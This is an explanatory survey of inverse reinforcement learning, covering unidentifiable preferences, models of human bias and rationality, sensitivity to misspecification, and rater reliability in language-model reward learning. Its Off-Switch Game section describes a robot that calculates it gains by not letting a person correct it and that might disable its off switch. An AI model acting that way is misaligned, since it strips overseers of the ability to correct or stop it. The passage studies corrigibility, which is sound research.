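One might hope that the robot could discover her impatience by watching her for long enough. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do so without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planning method p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same one. Four of them fit the woman's shopping:

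| How she chooses | What she wants | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 point for going to the near shop, 0 for anything else | Goes to the near shop |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 point for going to the near shop, 0 for anything else | Goes to the near shop |
| Follows the rule "go to the near shop" | Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | Goes to the near shop |
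| Gives in to impatience | Bread from the far shop | Goes to the near shop |

The first three rows can be constructed for any behaviour. For the first row, we give a point to whatever the person does in each situation. For the second, we reverse both the reward and the planning method, so the behaviour stays the same. For the third, we write down her behaviour as a rule and leave the reward out. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planning method could ignore the reward.

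The theorem assumes that the robot already knows the person's entire policy, so further observation would add no information. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best action unchanged, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would resolve many of the others. New environments don't resolve the ambiguity in the theorem, because an unknown planning method could produce any behaviour in them.

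The robot also has no safe compromise. For the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies the robot could follow, any policy it picks scores somewhere within that gap. A policy in the lower half loses at least half the gap compared with the best policy. The true reward function might instead be the negative of this one, in which case a policy in the upper half loses at least half the gap.

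### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planning method and the reward function. Such a program can't be much shorter than one that writes out the policy alone, since applying the planning method to the reward function produces the policy. But the odd explanations in the first three rows each need only the policy and a line or two of extra code. They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be, so the sensible one can't be much shorter. The sensible explanation is also about the same length as its opposite, which needs only two extra minus signs.

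They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify each bias precisely. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of their behaviour would need to include these details and a judgement about which choices were mistakes. People disagree about such judgements, and one person may change her mind after hearing an argument.

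This conjecture rests on informal reasoning. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. But in any ordinary language, the tie remains even if the conjecture is false, so the robot still has no answer.

### Assumptions that could settle it

People often agree in their everyday judgements of what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It excludes the second row of the table, but also the fourth, which is the true one.

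In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest the weaker assumption that people's errors tend to come from saving effort. This would also exclude the second row, because finding the worst action takes as much thought as finding the best. It would keep the impatient shopper if her impatience is a way of avoiding thought. But it doesn't exclude the third row, since following a rule takes little effort and someone who wants nothing has nothing to lose by following one.

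A robot could also try to learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, and searched for reward functions that made its output match the person's behaviour. They assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out someone who always picks the worst action, so they added one of two other assumptions. In one version, they gave the robot the person's reward function for some of the tasks. In the other, the network started out planning almost perfectly, so that training would settle on a near-rational explanation of the person's behaviour.

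They tested these methods on simulated people in small grids. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how often their moves would fail. The table gives the reward that a robot earned by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum:

| Method | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% |
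| Learn the bias, with some reward functions known | 90% |
| Learn the bias, starting close to rationality | 86% |
| Learn the bias with neither assumption | 3% |

The last method failed at inferring goals but was good at predicting moves. For a simulated person who chose perfectly, it predicted 72% of her moves in new grids, more than any other method. An exact planner predicted only 26%, partly because several moves were often equally good, yet the goals it inferred earned 98% of the maximum reward. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model of human behaviour has found the right goal.

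Shah and colleagues were pessimistic about learning biases because a neural network only approximates planning, and they judged that this loss outweighed the gain. Their detailed results are more encouraging. When people's choices contained no random noise, the exact planner, which made no allowance for bias, beat the network that was given some known rewards (88% to 99%, against 81% to 92%). When people were noisy as well as biased, the exact planner earned between 9% and 92%, and the network between 79% and 99%. These results all came from simulations, and the program allowed rewards only for being in a place, not for taking a particular action. That restriction excludes most explanations like the one in the first row of the earlier table.

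Designers who know of a particular bias can build it into the model. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) consider someone who crosses a city by taxi because taxis have served her well before. She never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster, so an ordinary learner may infer that she enjoys sitting in taxis. In their model, people choose noisily among familiar routines as well as single actions. They tested it on recordings of Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to reach a given Wikipedia article by clicking links. Because the game sets the target, they could check their inferences, and including routines made these considerably more accurate. But the number of ways to divide a path into routines can grow exponentially, which makes the method hard to use in larger settings.

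A robot that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes no bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through the night and misses the deadline. A robot that assumes she overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing at night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

### Overestimating how rational people are

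Many designers keep noisy rationality and only adjust β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting β too high is much worse than setting it too low. If the household robot assumes β = 0.1, five visits to the near shop lead it to assign a probability of 73% to the wrong answer. At β = 0.5 that probability is 99.3%, and at β = 2 the odds in favour of the wrong answer are about 485 million to one. More generally, when someone picks an option worse than her best by a gap *g*, the model gives her choice a probability of at most exp(−βg) under the true reward function.

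Setting β too low does less harm than setting it too high, because it only slows the robot's learning. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if a person chooses perfectly, the true reward function fits best whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. When it is included, a reward function that exaggerates the advantage of the person's choice fits better than the true one. This exaggeration usually does little harm, since the robot needs to rank the options correctly more than it needs the exact gaps between their rewards.

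One proposal is to fit β in advance by asking people to act on a reward function the robot already knows. In simulation, this worked about as well as knowing the true β when people were noisily rational. It also helped when they were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about their luck. One reason is that the best β for an optimistic person changed from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on one task did not carry over to the next.

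A good fit did not always help identify what people wanted either. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, noisy rationality could match their behaviour closely with almost any reward function. The same problem arises with the impatient shopper, who would visit the near shop whatever she thought of the bread at the far one.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who were told which goal to pursue. Each person gave demonstrations through a deliberately awkward interface and chose between pairs of trajectories. Fitting β improved the inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. When it used the same β for both kinds, it kept asking for demonstrations that people found hard to give. Seven people are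 too few to show how large the benefit would usually be, but it makes sense that a model of one person would need different values of β for easy and difficult tasks.

Even when β is the same for both, a robot can learn more from comparisons than from demonstrations, as it did in simulation when people were very noisy. A noisy demonstration is often aimless and about equally likely under any goal, whereas the robot can choose a pair of trajectories for which either answer is useful.

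### What mistakes can reveal

A robot can also learn things from a person's errors that it could not learn from perfect choices. A perfect chooser takes the 10-minute route to work whether the alternative takes 11 minutes or 20. At β = 0.5, a noisily rational commuter takes it 62% of the time when the alternative takes 11 minutes and 99% of the time when it takes 20, so a robot that watches her for long enough can learn how much the extra time matters to her. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a robot can infer the reward function completely from noisy choices but learn nothing about it from perfect ones.

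Systematic errors can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible reward functions, so identifying the right one takes two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her reward function, and the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the robot learned about one bit from watching her. It could infer this only because it knew how far ahead she planned.

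They also tried eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, in small random problems. For seven of them, at least one setting made the behaviour more informative than perfect choice, given the correct model. The exception was a simplified version of prospect theory. They suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, but did not test this on anyone.

When the robot instead assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. This can happen because the researchers scored a conclusion by −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gives to the true reward function, so a confident wrong conclusion scores higher, which is worse, than an uncertain one. The household robot scores 5.0 after five visits to the near shop, while a robot that stayed at 50% would score 0.69. But Chan and colleagues fixed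 β at 10 in this comparison. The results of Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a lower, fitted β would probably have reduced the error by making the robot less confident.

A robot with an approximate model of a person's bias often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This was true when the model had the right kind of irrationality but not its exact strength, and when it correctly included short-sightedness but used the wrong formula for it.

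### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model lets a robot infer a nearly correct goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

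The discouraging theorem covers actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. However small the permitted error in the model, a person's policy could stay within it and still lead the robot to infer a badly wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the robot's data. If the robot has recorded an angle of 12.3 degrees, this person is unusually likely to choose exactly 12.3 but no more likely than expected to choose 12.2 or 12.4, a pattern real people are unlikely to show.

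The encouraging theorem excludes her by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least *c* (statisticians call this strong log-concavity). The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's policy and the model

If *c* = 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the limit applies to the *squared* error, halving the limit on the error requires reducing the model's divergence to a quarter of its value.

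The impatient shopper doesn't satisfy this assumption. If she goes to the near shop however good the far one is, the curvature is zero and the theorem gives no limit. A short-sighted person can therefore be very hard to learn from, even though the theorem looks reassuring.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence for people who discount the future too much. A person with discount factor γ multiplies a reward by γ for every step she has to wait. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true γ of 0.8 and an assumed γ of 0.9, the limit is 50. A model that gave all five actions equal probability could never have a divergence above 1.6, so the limit is of little use in this case.

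The experiments are more useful. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from this play and had a robot infer the pad's position. As they mixed more of the cloned policy into the robot's model of the human, its error shrank steadily. But the robot had only one number to infer, and the mixing moved its model directly towards the correct one. In practice, researchers who revise a human model can't be sure they are moving it in the right direction.

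Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude, more pessimistically, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very slight mismatch between the model and real behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. If the far shop is worth 1 point more than the near one, an estimate of 100 points is a long way off but still leads the robot to the right shop. If the far shop is worth only 0.01 points more, an estimate of −0.01 is very close but leads the robot to the wrong shop. Their measure first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, including differences of scale. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when their rankings are exact opposites.

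The two measures can differ greatly when a person is nearly indifferent. Suppose she goes to the far shop 51% of the time, which at β = 0.5 means she values it 0.08 points more than the near one. If a small flaw in the model has the same effect as changing 51% to 49%, the robot infers that she values the near shop 0.08 points more. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's. If the robot only buys bread, she loses 0.08 points a trip, so Hong and colleagues' measure seems fairer. Skalse and Abate's is safer if the robot will use the inferred reward in many new situations, where a small difference could have large consequences.

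*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) helps to explain when a wrong β does harm. It defines a model as robust to an error if the robot still learns a reward function that ranks policies correctly. A model with the wrong constant β is robust in this sense, because the error only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. This result assumes that the robot has unlimited data and can rescale the rewards freely. Ghosal and colleagues' simulated robot had only five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 reward functions, so it was much less able to compensate for a wrong β.

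### When a robot has reason to accept correction

If the robot has inferred the wrong goal, the person may still be able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot designed to benefit her would let her do so. The robot has a plan worth U to her, but it can only estimate U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she is perfectly rational, letting her decide is never worse than the other two options, because she stops the robot only when the plan would harm her.

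A noisily rational person sometimes stops a good plan or allows a bad one. She allows the plan with probability

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

(In the original paper β has the opposite meaning, with 0 for perfect choice.) Suppose the household robot is about to leave for the near shop. Compared with staying at home, the trip is worth 2 points to her if she prefers that shop and −2 if she prefers the other. At β = 0.5 she gives the right answer 73% of the time. The robot's expected results depend on how often it has seen her at the near shop:

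| Visits seen | Probability that she prefers the near shop | Reward for leaving at once | Reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.97 | 1.45 |

From the second visit on, the robot calculates that it will do better if it doesn't ask. Because it was wrong about her impatience, it now has the wrong goal and no reason to let her correct it.

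Changing β doesn't help if the robot uses the same value for her shopping and her answers. Her answer then counts for exactly as much as one visit, so after two visits no single answer could change the robot's conclusion. If the robot used β = 2 for her answers, because answering a direct question correctly is easier than breaking a habit, it would keep asking until it had seen four visits. A low β is therefore a cautious assumption when the robot learns from what she does, but not when it decides whether to ask her.

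For a plan whose value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of P(allow)) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on how good the plan is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When the robot is certain of the plan's value, the first term is zero, and the robot has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion with a more general version of the game.

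Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from. In their game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

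### Wants that do not fit on one scale

So far we have assumed that the woman has a reward function and that the robot's task is to find it. Tan and colleagues doubt this. They argue that people often hold values they can't compare on a single scale, and that people work out their preferences from their reasons and values, often differently in different situations.

Suppose a friend of hers runs the far shop, but going there means getting home later to her children. She can't decide between the shops, even after the far shop cuts its price by ten cents. A reward function can't represent this exactly, because if the two options were equal before, the cheaper bread should now make the far shop better. Noisy rationality can imitate her hesitation, since a difference of ten cents barely changes the probabilities. But a robot that acts on the inferred reward would choose between her friend and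 her children on the basis of ten cents.

Tan and colleagues also point out that a reward for each moment can't express goals that extend over time, such as visiting two shops in turn so that neither closes. A designer can often solve this by including the last shop visited in the state, but recording a longer history makes the state much larger. Tan and colleagues list more direct alternatives, such as reward functions that return several numbers, or rules written in temporal logic.

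"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" accepts that reward functions can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs, which would include carrying a cup of coffee or crossing a room. For a general assistant, it proposes aiming instead for the standards that people would agree a good assistant should meet. This avoids treating every purchase as showing what someone values. But a robot that tries to learn those standards by watching people still has to decide which actions follow them and which are lapses, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to that decision too.

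### Comparing a language model's answers

Developers of language models face many of the same problems, because they often learn a reward function by applying the choice formula, usually with a fixed β, to people's choices between two answers. The fixed value only sets the scale of the rewards if all raters are equally reliable, but it distorts the rewards if reliability varies. Suppose half the raters have β = 2 and the other half choose at random. When one answer is better by 1 point, 69% of raters pick it, and when it is better by 3 points, 75% do. A model with a single β estimates the second gap to be only about 1.4 times as large as the first, instead of three times. It still ranks the answers correctly, but it penalises a serious factual error only a little more than a clumsy sentence.

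Systematic errors can change the ranking too. If raters don't have time to check the facts and usually pick the more confident answer, the formula treats confidence as something they want, just as the household robot mistook impatience for a preference about bread. Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that even accurate comparisons can mislead if the list of answers contains near-copies.
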